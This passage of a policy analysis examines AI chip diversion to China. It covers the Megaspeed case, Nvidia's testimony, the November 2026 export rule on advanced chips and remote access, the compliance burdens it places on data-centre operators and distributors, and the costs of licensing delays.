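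The missing chips were not necessarily diverted, since some could have been in storage, in transit or at sites the inventory did not cover. Epoch AI therefore assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 went to China. The Information later reported a much larger amount, $7.5 billion of diverted chips. Its report and Bloomberg's can both be right only if Megaspeed acquired far more hardware than the $4.6 billion that Bloomberg could trace.

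In an unusually public joint statement in November, the Justice and Commerce departments confirmed that they are investigating Megaspeed (Department of Justice, 2026). The inquiry began in 2024, and the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into possible export violations, as Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports. Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. The next month, US agents and Singapore officials visited Megaspeed together and interviewed Alice Huang, an executive whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence (The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026)).

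Singapore's police found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning to the country. Investigations there continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed to the Entity List. The rule covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand and cites a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule does not say any diversion took place. BIS can list a company on the basis of risk alone, so the listing does not establish what happened to the 50,000 chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law.

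In its defence, Nvidia told the Financial Times that it blocked Megaspeed in June 2025 even though BIS had neither listed the company nor sent an "is informed" letter, the formal notice that a seller needs a licence to supply a particular customer (Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Nvidia has a fair point about the delay, since BIS took another 17 months to list Megaspeed. But the block is harder to reconcile with the claim that there was no evidence of diversion, because by then Commerce had asked for the sales records and Nvidia had worries of its own.

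### What Huang told Congress

Huang answered questions from two House committees behind closed doors for 11 hours on 1 December 2026. His prepared statement said "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that by the end of the day Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. The committee's Republican majority said Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks Nvidia had made, or why it stopped selling.

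Two days later he told a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee that he believed, with regret, that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips inside (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). This time he said the reason for the Megaspeed block was that Nvidia's inspectors had the impression the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he also said he had known since 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips. Nvidia was therefore denying any evidence of diversion in 2025 while its chief executive knew that investigators suspected a major customer. When Warren asked him about the earlier denials, he said that they were not a lie and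 that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang says he believes Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them or would do so. This does not rule out sales to customers who diverted chips without Nvidia believing it. The distinction matters legally because criminal liability under the export rules requires a wilful violation. Grunewald and Fist argue that this gives exporters a reason to check no more than the law demands, since a seller who looks harder may learn things it would have to act on.

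The statement describes a global compliance team and a new technology, Fleet Intelligence, meant to help detect smuggling by locating chips. Nvidia has also appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, both new posts, and its board has a new committee on export controls. Huang conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asked for a partnership with government. The statement contains no estimate of how many chips have been diverted or what compliance costs, and no argument that tighter enforcement would hurt honest customers.

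The senators were also imprecise about the problem. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the chairman, Tim Scott, listed smuggling, third-country intermediaries and remote access together as ways to evade or violate the controls, although most remote access had been lawful until two weeks before the hearing.

### Which parts of the case survive

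The claim that there is no evidence of diversion no longer holds, and Huang himself has dropped it. His narrower claim, that Nvidia complied with the rules, is unresolved. Investigators have not published a finding that Nvidia broke them.

The argument from weight was never strong, because Nvidia's chips also come in single servers, which are much easier to ship than racks. Prosecutors say that $510 million worth of servers reached China within two months. If the lack of service and support made smuggled machines a bad investment, Chinese buyers should have demanded a deep discount. But reports cited by Grunewald and Fist suggest that smuggled chips in 2024 cost not much more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks.

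Doubts about anonymous sellers are more persuasive. They apply to most of the CNAS estimate and to the seller-based half of Epoch AI's model. The other half of that model depends on a detection rate that nobody has independently measured. A sceptic could reasonably believe a total of 200,000 or 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A total in the low thousands is much harder to defend, given the plea deal, the customs gap and the size of the Supermicro case.

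Nvidia is also right that diverted chips are a small share of its worldwide sales, probably a few percent. But the same chips may be a quarter or a third of the computing power in Chinese hands, which the export controls exist to limit. Even so, Epoch AI judges in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to come close to the largest American cloud companies.

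Diverted chips that make up a few percent of world sales can be a much larger share of sales in a region such as Southeast Asia, where several of the known schemes operated. There is no public figure for the diverted share in Malaysia or Singapore, which is needed to judge how many of the orders stopped there were legitimate.

The known cases also vary widely in size. If undetected diversion follows the same pattern, close checks on a handful of very large buyers would catch most of it, and a modest customer like the Johor company would matter little. Chipmakers could argue for targeted enforcement on this basis without denying that smuggling exists. But undetected diversion may not follow the pattern, because large schemes may be easier to find. In 2024, reporters found dozens of Chinese dealers offering from a few dozen to a couple of thousand chips, and nobody has established how many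 of those chips came from a few big suppliers.

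## What compliance requires of exporters, distributors and data-centre operators

Nobody knows what share of orders from Malaysia or Singapore would end in diversion, so sellers have to check all of them. The November 2026 rule added to these checks and gave data-centre operators duties that last as long as they rent out the chips.

### The text of the November 2026 rule

The rule contains a destination licence requirement and an end-use control, and a company can fall under one, both or neither. It uses the term "advanced SI" for what were previously called advanced AI chips, because an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

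Under the destination requirement, a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them between companies within any of these countries. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restored earlier licence requirements for countries in BIS groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

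The exemption for US-headquartered buyers also covers buyers whose ultimate parent is in the United States. Eligibility depends on the final recipient or end user, so the Johor company cannot qualify by ordering from Dell. Sellers using the exemption must file reports, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has posted instructions that it warns may change.

The end-use control, in the new section 744.24 of the regulations, applies when a seller has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre above the 12 million TPP threshold. Only customers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country count, which in practice mostly means Chinese customers. BIS applies the control to data centres "wherever located", so a site in Japan or Norway is covered if it serves enough Chinese-headquartered customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*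 (Johnson, 2026) instead describes a restriction on data centres in arms-embargoed nations. The exemption for US-headquartered buyers applies only to the destination requirement. An American cloud company can therefore receive chips in Johor without a destination licence and still need a licence under section 744.24 because of the customers it serves there.

Several details widen the end-use control:

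- It covers indirect access. An operator that rents to a local reseller has to count the computing power that the reseller passes on to a Chinese-headquartered client.
- It adds up computing power across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
- It has no minimum for US content. Export rules often ignore a small amount of controlled American content inside a foreign-made product, but here a single controlled chip brings a server assembled in Taiwan or Malaysia under the rule.
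- It applies to later changes of use, even by a company that bought the servers second-hand and had no part in the original sale.

The rule also affects chip design. For designers from countries that now need a licence, BIS removed some of the ways foundries and packaging companies could show that a chip was not a controlled data-centre chip. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, summarises the result as a licence requirement for chips that foundries such as TSMC and Samsung make for designers in China or the four Southeast Asian countries. A small Malaysian design firm may face this requirement even if it has never bought an Nvidia server.

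The rule took effect on the day of its publication, before anyone could comment on it:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 19 December 2026 | A 30-day allowance ends for qualifying shipments that were already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Operators that were already above the threshold must have a licence |

The licence deadline comes only 29 days after the comment period ends. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key subjects for industry comments, but operators would be unwise to count on changes before February.

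Exporters may also find it harder than usual to learn how BIS will interpret the rule. They normally ask BIS staff, who must now interpret a rule that other officials wrote. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS has, however, published answers to frequently asked questions.

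### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

The threshold is an amount of computing power, so the number of chips it allows depends on the model. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. Under the 12,000,000 threshold, an operator can therefore give Chinese-headquartered customers access to at most 757 H100s without a licence.

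The same calculation for other chips, using the speeds Nvidia publishes, gives very different numbers:

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 (2024) | 36,000 | 334 |
| Rubin (2026) | 140,000 | 86 |

Nvidia sells Rubin chips in racks of 72. At a TPP of 140,000 per chip, one rack totals about 10.1 million, which is below the threshold. But Nvidia also advertises a higher speed for running finished models, which would give a TPP of about 200,000 per chip and put a single rack over the threshold. An operator with one rack needs to know which figure counts. With each generation, it also takes fewer chips to reach a threshold fixed in TPP, so the rule will become stricter unless BIS raises the threshold.

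The 12 million threshold is low for the data-centre business but not trivial for the training that BIS wants to prevent. It equals about 758 H100s, which fill about 95 servers, draw roughly one megawatt and cost about $19 million at $25,000 a chip. Large data-centre campuses now run to hundreds of megawatts. But the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 2.8 million hours of chip time on a variant of the H100 with the same processing speed. An operator with 758 of those chips could supply that much time in about five months.

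The threshold counts only computing power for Chinese-headquartered companies and the others named in the rule, so an operator with 10,000 chips and no such customers stays at zero. Garcia Herrero writes that the threshold covers almost any AI data centre, which is right only about the size of the sites. It is less clear how many operators this helps, since she also finds that Chinese firms dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia. An operator with fewer than 758 H100s in total cannot cross the threshold, whoever its customers are, but in Malaysia it still needs a destination licence to buy more.

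### What a data-centre operator has to do

Suppose the Johor company gets its servers after all and grows to two linked sites, one with 1,000 H100s and one with 500 B200s.

The company first classifies its hardware. The control covers the chips, computers that contain them, and other products that contain them but that BIS classifies elsewhere, for example as encryption equipment. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately. This step costs little because the company can usually get the classification and the TPP from Nvidia or Dell, but the company also needs an inventory of which chips are at which site.

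Next it traces its customers' ownership. The licence requirement depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a game studio registered in Singapore with local staff counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. BIS also expects data centres, foundries and exporters to perform "robust due diligence" that includes any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the countries concerned. This check is wider than the licence requirement. A Chinese fund with a 15 percent stake would not normally make a customer's ultimate parent Chinese, but the Johor company should identify the stake and record why it concluded that no licence was necessary.

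Company registers only partly help operators find out who owns a customer. Malaysia and Singapore require companies to record the people who ultimately own them, but a parent can hold its shares through a company in the Cayman Islands or the British Virgin Islands, where outsiders can see much less. The operator then depends on what the customer is willing to disclose.

It then adds up the computing power:

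| Customer | Ultimate parent | Chips | TPP that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank in Kuala Lumpur | Malaysia | 400 H100s | 0 |
| Game studio in Singapore | China | 300 H100s | 4.75 million |
| Malaysian reseller with one client | Client's parent is in China | 200 B200s | 7.20 million |
| Total | | | 11.95 million |

The company is about 50,000 TPP below the threshold, so it can rent the game studio three more H100s, but a fourth would take it over. If the sites were not linked, it could treat them separately, and neither would come close to the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest. However, operators link sites so that idle chips in one can take on work from the other, and separation would limit this.

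The total also depends on whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. Morrison Foerster describes it as applying to access for "companies", which suggests adding all such customers together. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* and the rule's introduction refer to access for "an entity". If each customer had its own limit, the Johor company would be well below the limit for both customers. A cautious operator will add them together, because the penalty for misreading the rule is much larger than the rent from a few more chips.

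The exemption for commercial recommender systems further complicates compliance. If the reseller's client is an online shop that uses half its chips to choose which products to show, the company could argue that those chips don't count, but it would need evidence of what the client runs. Cloud companies generally promise not to look at their customers' work, and some customers would leave a company that did.

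If the total exceeds the threshold, the transaction needs a licence. The seller normally applies for new chips, while the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer applies for a change of use. The regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require an application for advanced chips to include a purchase order or an equivalent contract, although the order may be conditional on BIS's approval. So the buyer has to negotiate prices and quantities before it knows whether it will be allowed to take delivery.

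After that the operator has to keep checking, because the total can change even if no new chips arrive. A Chinese group may buy the bank, the reseller may find a second client, or engineers may connect a third site. In practice the operator needs contracts that limit resale, allow audits and require customers to report changes of ownership. Operators with long leases signed before November may have to renegotiate them.

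### What a distributor has to do

A distributor does most of its compliance work before the sale, but it knows much less than an operator about how the buyer will use the chips. It has to establish who the final user is and where the machines will be installed, usually through a signed statement from the buyer. It traces the buyer's ownership as an operator does. For a sale to one of the five named countries, it must obtain a licence or show that the end user qualifies as US-headquartered and file the report. If the buyer is a reseller, the distributor has to repeat all this for the reseller's customer.

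Then it has to compare the order with the warning signs. BIS's guidance of May 2025 directed exporters to several of them:

- The customer was founded, or began to buy advanced chips, only after the first controls of October 2022.
- Its ownership is unclear, or its ultimate parent is in China or another country of concern.
- It will not explain the intended use, or nobody can verify its address.
- The data centre cannot show that it has the power, cooling and space to run the equipment.

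Some of these signs are stronger evidence than others. A site without enough power cannot run the servers, so a buyer who wants to send them there needs to explain why. The date is weak evidence, because demand for AI chips rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and many honest cloud companies have bought their first advanced chips since then. A distributor that refused customers on the date alone would turn away much of the industry, but combined with the other signs, the date still helps the distributor decide which customers to examine first.

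A distributor that sees a warning sign must find an explanation before it ships. It can ask for an electricity contract, visit the site or call the landlord. If the answers are good, it should record them, since exporters generally have to keep their records for five years. If the answers are not good, it can apply to BIS for a licence or drop the order.

### What the checks cost

Official estimates of the paperwork are small. The Department of Commerce (2025) invited comments on one collection of export licensing and reporting forms. PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks OK to Keep Tracking Export Shenanigans*, a summary of the notice that followed in March 2026, gives totals of 2,224,151 respondents and 97,456 hours a year, or a little over two and a half minutes each. Most of these respondents are probably separate filings, because the United States has only about 300,000 exporting companies, though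 PolicyRisk takes them to be businesses. The collection covers exports of all kinds and dates from before the November rule. The estimate leaves out almost all of the work described above because it covers reporting to the government, not the investigation behind the report.

Much of the cost is fixed. A company needs someone who understands the rules, a subscription to an ownership database and access to a lawyer, whether it has five customers or five hundred. The following example uses invented figures to illustrate this for two operators that both rent out H100s at $2 an hour and keep them busy 70 percent of the time.

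| | Small operator | Large operator |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Annual revenue | $12.3 million | $1,226 million |
| Annual compliance spending | $0.4 million | $4 million |
| Share of revenue | 3.3 percent | 0.3 percent |

The large operator spends ten times as much, but its spending is only a tenth as large relative to its revenue. It probably already has an export compliance department, so much of that spending would not be new. Nvidia, Dell and the largest American cloud companies are in this position, unlike a regional cloud company that opened last year.

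Distributors are also badly placed to pay for checks, because they earn little on each sale. On a $2 million order with a 7 percent gross margin, a distributor makes $140,000. A site visit and a legal opinion for $20,000 would take a seventh of that, but the same $20,000 is negligible on a $200 million order. Sellers therefore have a reason to investigate large customers and refuse small ones, even though large customers account for most of the diversion that prosecutors and journalists have found.

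Penalties for violations can far exceed the cost of compliance paperwork. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can impose a civil penalty per violation of $300,000, adjusted upwards for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations carry criminal penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from handling US exports, which would be worse for a server maker than any fine.

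Fines are usually below the maximum. In January 2026 Exyte, a German engineering company, settled for $1.5 million over a transfer inside China of goods worth about $2.8 million, Crowell & Moring reports. The fine was 54 percent of the goods' value. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over roughly $1.1 billion of hard drives sold to Huawei, or about 27 percent. Neither case concerned AI chips, but both suggest that a seller that violates export controls on a large order can be fined more than its profit on the sale.

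### Why a "knowledge" standard leads to over-compliance

Under the export rules, a seller knows something if it is certain of it or aware of a high probability that it is true. BIS can infer that awareness if the seller disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning others. The standard is meant to keep sellers from protecting themselves by asking fewer questions.

An honest seller cannot tell when it has done enough to vet a buyer. If chips it sold later turn up in China, the warning signs will look obvious to investigators who know the outcome, but the seller has to decide without that knowledge. BIS does not, however, penalise a seller for refusing an honest buyer.

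The $100 million order from the earlier comparison of scarce and slack markets gives an idea of how strong this incentive is. Refusing it cost Nvidia $1 million when chips were scarce and $75 million when they were plentiful. A server maker with a 10 percent margin would lose $10 million in a slack market. Refusing is the better choice if the chance of a penalty is greater than the loss from refusing divided by the size of the penalty:

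| Seller's loss from refusing | Refuses if the chance of the maximum penalty ($200 million) exceeds | Refuses if the chance of a penalty in proportion to Exyte's ($54 million) exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (Nvidia, scarce market) | 0.5 percent | 1.9 percent |
| $10 million (server maker, slack market) | 5 percent | 19 percent |
| $75 million (Nvidia, slack market) | 37.5 percent | Never |

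When chips are scarce, then, a seller who sees even a one or two percent chance of diversion can be better off refusing the sale. The calculation leaves out criminal charges, political attention and the long-term value of a customer, the last of which would make sellers more patient. But it suggests that over-compliance should be worst when demand is strongest, as demand was in late 2026.

Nvidia's behaviour before the rule fits this. By July it had more than halved its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips and tightened its vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, according to *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026). In early November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling data-centre partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026).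 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* describes the restriction as global. No US regulation contained such a percentage. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that foreign cloud providers rushed to respond.

Nvidia's 49 percent ceiling also matches the later legal threshold poorly. If all customers pay the same price per chip, an operator with 1,000 H100s could rent 490 of them to Chinese firms under Nvidia's limit, while the November rule lets it rent out 757 without a licence. An operator with 10,000 could rent out 4,900 under Nvidia's limit, more than six times what the rule allows without a licence. Nvidia's policy was stricter than the coming law for small operators and much looser for large ones. However, Nvidia announced its limit about two weeks before BIS published the threshold,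 and some of the customers it dropped in July may have deserved to be dropped. The shipment halt in late November went further than either step. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, connects the halt to the new licence requirement.

The presumption that BIS set for foundries in January 2025 is strict, but a foundry that rebuts it in one of the permitted ways knows it has done enough. Section 744.24 is less clear. It specifies an exact amount of computing power but leaves the operator and its suppliers to judge how much they should know about the customer.

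### How much of this is ordinary customer checking

Defenders of the rule can argue that sellers of expensive, controlled equipment should know their customers anyway. Nvidia's customers buy machines that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, often on credit, and any lender would want to know who owns the borrower and whether the data centre has power. Even small banks have complied for years with requirements to identify the owners of their corporate customers.

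The legal duty to trace ownership is not new either. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the ultimate-parent requirement predates the diffusion rule. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* concludes that exporters cannot rely only on a buyer's location, such as Singapore or Malaysia. An exporter that has checked parents since November 2023 already does most of this work when it sells hardware. If it has not, the cost of starting now comes from a rule it should already have been following, and should not be counted as a cost of the new one.

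Data centres also had notice. In February 2026, nine months before the rule, Morgan Lewis' *Key US export controls considerations for global data center projects* placed them "on the front lines of national security laws" and advised them to adopt risk-based checks. BIS's January 2026 rule on licensed sales to China had already required checks on customers and a list of remote users.

This reply is convincing for exporters and for initial checks on new customers, but less so for the tasks that begin after delivery. Few operators had a legal reason to identify a reseller's clients, total their customers' chips by the nationality of the parent companies, or ask whether a workload was a recommender system. Banks do monitor their customers continuously, but they have had decades of guidance on what supervisors expect, compared with three weeks for data centres.

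The burden will therefore be uneven, even among equally honest companies. An operator that rents to a few Malaysian banks can check ownership once, add a few clauses to its contracts and review them every year. An operator that sells through resellers, or has several customers with Chinese parents, has to keep a running total, which can change because of its customers' own customers. It may decide that the cheapest way to comply is to stop serving such customers while it is still well below the threshold, including those the rule would have allowed it to keep.

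## What licence delays and halted shipments cost

An honest buyer can pass every check and still wait months for its chips. Since 19 November 2026, the Johor company has needed a licence before Dell may ship to it. While BIS considers the application, the company keeps paying for its site and loans.

### How an application moves through Washington

BIS issues the licence, but other departments can object. GAO, the audit office of Congress, lists Defense, Energy and State as the departments that also help to review applications. Each stage has a legal deadline, as CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* explains:

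- BIS has nine days for a first review, after which it may refer the application to the other departments.
- Those departments have 30 days to make a recommendation.
- If they disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee and then, if necessary, to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy.
- BIS must decide the application or refer it to the president within 90 days of receiving it.

The clock stops only in a few circumstances, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer a question. If BIS misses a deadline, the applicant does not get a licence automatically and has to keep waiting. In April 2026 Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, introduced the *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* in the U.S. Congress to speed up decisions. The bill notes that the law already requires the Commerce Secretary to ensure that licences are decided quickly.

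### The backlog of 2025 and 2026

BIS took an average of 38 days per licence application in fiscal year 2023, well within the time limit. It processed nearly 38,000 applications that year and approved 85 percent of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

Around 5 February 2025, about two weeks into the Trump administration, BIS paused many reviews. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) reported that an industry official with more than twenty years' experience had never seen the agency stop like this. The Semiconductor Industry Association expected a gradual return to normal, but the pause lasted months.

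In fiscal 2025 the average wait rose to 62 days and the number of applications processed fell to 30,500. Senator Warren cited both figures in a July 2026 letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The fiscal year began in October 2024, four months before the pause, so waits after the pause were probably longer than that average.

Staffing may explain part of the slowdown. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) reports that BIS has about 500 people and that several long-serving officials left in the administration's first year. The Commerce Department as a whole has lost roughly 20 percent of its staff, according to Warren's letter, which asks how many of those people left BIS. The letter also cites press reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, may have held up applications so that he could go through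 large amounts of paperwork.

Companies describe much longer waits than the official average. CSIS surveyed exporters between January and March 2026 and got usable answers from 31, about two thirds of them in the semiconductor industry. Of those who gave review times, 56 percent reported an average above 180 days, and only 22 percent reported one within the legal limit. Some firms had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials to learn the status of an application, an expense smaller firms can less easily afford. In August, the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) found that some applications had been pending for one to two years.

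Both the survey answers and the official average can be right. The official figure covers all kinds of goods, many of them routine, and it probably counts only finished applications, so an application still pending since 2025 would not raise the average. The CSIS survey went out through trade associations with an interest in faster licensing, and firms with bad experiences were more likely to reply.

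Most respondents also sell to China, and several believed that BIS was holding China-bound applications at the final stage. The 20 firms that named China as a primary market reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the seven that did not. Seven firms is a very small sample, but 135 days is probably a better estimate of the wait for a Malaysian chip order than an average that includes every routine export.

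### The November halt

TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) cites Financial Times sources who say the length of the freeze will depend on how quickly Nvidia and its partners work out how to comply with the rule. Nvidia declined to comment, and Dell and Supermicro did not respond. The sources saw little sign of the softer line that many had hoped for from Huang, who returned as chief executive that week.

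The halt went less far beyond the rule than it might seem. A buyer without a US parent company needed a licence from 19 November, and an application filed that day would still have been in BIS's nine-day first review when the halt became public. A seller therefore could not lawfully have shipped the Johor company's servers that week unless they were already in transit when the rule took effect.

The halt went further than the rule required if it also stopped orders from US-headquartered buyers, who do not need the destination licence, or qualifying shipments already in transit, which had until 19 December. The reports name countries but not customers, so it is unclear how many of these orders Nvidia held back. They do not mention Brazil, which the rule also covers.

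Much of the disruption came from BIS putting the rule into effect immediately, before anyone could obtain a licence. A 90-day grace period would have spared honest buyers most of it, but it would also have given smugglers time to stock up, which is presumably why BIS did not offer one.

Operators that already served Chinese customers above the threshold did get 90 days, but an executive at a cloud provider told the Financial Times that "no one knows how to apply for this license". If such an operator applied on 19 November and BIS used its full 90 days, the decision would come on 17 February 2027, the day of the deadline. If the operator first took two weeks to understand the form, it would have an answer by the deadline only if BIS decided in less than the 90 days the law allows.

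By 7 December there were no reports that shipments had resumed. *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, describes a scramble for licences among "neoclouds", companies that buy Nvidia chips and lease out the computing power.

### The suspended loans

Banks reacted before Nvidia's halt became public. On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* (2026) reported that bankers had frozen work on a loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore-based neocloud. The loan was to fund Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre for use by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Bankers at five lenders had discussed pulling out or not joining. DBS, the Singaporean bank arranging the loan, declined to comment, and Aolani said it was working with regulators and lenders so the project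 could proceed in full compliance.

The Financial Times later put the suspended credit at about $500 million, which is almost certainly the same loan. The Business Times reported that banks were still evaluating the deal, but according to TechSpot's summary, bankers had agreed to finance the project and then stopped issuing credit.

The Aolani loan is weak evidence of what enforcement costs buyers without Chinese customers. At $25,000 a chip, $480 million would buy about 19,000 H100s, or 25 times what the rule lets an operator provide to Chinese-headquartered companies without a licence. Even if half the money went on other equipment, this would still be the kind of project the rule was written to control. Aolani's losses therefore come from extending the control to remote access.

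The same is true of most of the other loans in the news. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 25 November that four loans, together worth $7.8 billion, faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. The largest, $6.6 billion, is for Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian sites serve ByteDance among others. Citigroup and JPMorgan added export-control terms to it, according to *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026). Faisal reports that these terms make the borrower responsible for complying with US rules and could let the lenders declare a default. One bank turned down a $372 million loan to Digital Halo, which serves Alibaba and other customers.

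Lenders are also asking whether PaleBlueDot, a Californian neocloud, needs a licence for a site in South Korea that would serve the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. South Korea is not one of the five named countries, so any need for a licence would come from the customer.

Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud, is a better test because the reports do not mention a Chinese customer. Nvidia is developing it with Nokia and the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. In September Zankore signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion. AsiaOne reports that its lenders now want to know whether the chips can legally go to Indonesia, and whether Washington might delay, deny or withdraw the licences. The lenders' efforts to share the loan with other banks have stalled, and Zankore has not drawn any of the money. Most of the public evidence that the rule is holding up finance for projects without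 Chinese tenants comes from this one loan.

### What a month's delay costs

Suppose a data centre in Johor is to hold 8,000 chips, which rent for $3 an hour each and are in use 70 percent of the time. A month has about 730 hours, so a month's delay puts off this much rent:

8,000 × 730 × 0.7 × $3 = $12.3 million

Rental prices vary with chip model and contract length. The same calculation gives $8.2 million at $2 an hour and $16.4 million at $4, so anyone with a real quote can scale the result. The other inputs below are also round assumptions, not market data.

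An operator saves some running costs while its data centre is empty. The chips would draw about 10 megawatts, which would cost $0.9 million a month at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, and maintenance and support would cost another $0.4 million. Saving this $1.3 million reduces the operator's lost income for the month to $11.0 million.

This figure already includes the cost of the idle building, the power contract and the interest, because the rent would have paid those bills. Adding them would count them twice. They do belong in the calculation when the operator will still collect the rent later, because it then has to pay for the site for an extra month.

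Whether the operator will collect the rent later depends mainly on who owns the chips during the wait. If the operator has not paid for them, they can arrive a month late and still work for as many months as planned. If it has already paid and the chips sit in a warehouse, they earn nothing during the delay, and newer models will still make them obsolete on the same date.

The table below assumes that the building cost $105 million and that the chips, with their servers and networking, cost $288 million, or $36,000 per chip. It also assumes that loans carry 8 percent annual interest and that the chips lose their value evenly over five years.

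| Cost of one month's delay, $ million | Chips not yet paid for | Chips already paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Interest on the building | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Reserved power and staff | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interest on the chips | 0 | 1.9 |
| Value the chips lose while idle | 0 | 4.8 |
| Profit received late, or lost | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Total | 2.2 | 11.0 |

The $1.0 million is the cost of receiving every later profit a month late. A profit of $3.1 million a month for five years is worth about $153 million today, discounted at 8 percent a year, and a month's interest on that is $1.0 million.

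The $2.2 million total holds only if the operator pays a price that reflects the chips' age on arrival, or gets a newer model. If its contract fixes the old price for the old model, the operator still saves the interest on the chips but bears their loss of value, and the month's delay costs $9.1 million. When chips are scarce, a supplier has little reason to renegotiate.

The assumed five-year life may also be too long. Customers who can rent Nvidia's much faster new models will pay less for older ones, so a chip probably loses more of its value in its first years than in its last. If the chips lasted three years instead of five, they would lose $8.0 million of value a month, and at $3 an hour the operator would make no profit even without a delay.

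The next table applies the two monthly totals to several possible waits for a licence.

| Wait | Decision date if filed on 19 November 2026 | Cost if chips not paid for, $ million | Cost if chips paid for, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 days (BIS average in 2025) | 20 January 2027 | 4 | 22 |
| 90 days (legal limit) | 17 February 2027 | 7 | 33 |
| 135 days (median for CSIS's seven non-China exporters) | 3 April 2027 | 10 | 49 |
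| 180 days (exceeded by 56 percent in CSIS's survey) | 18 May 2027 | 13 | 65 |

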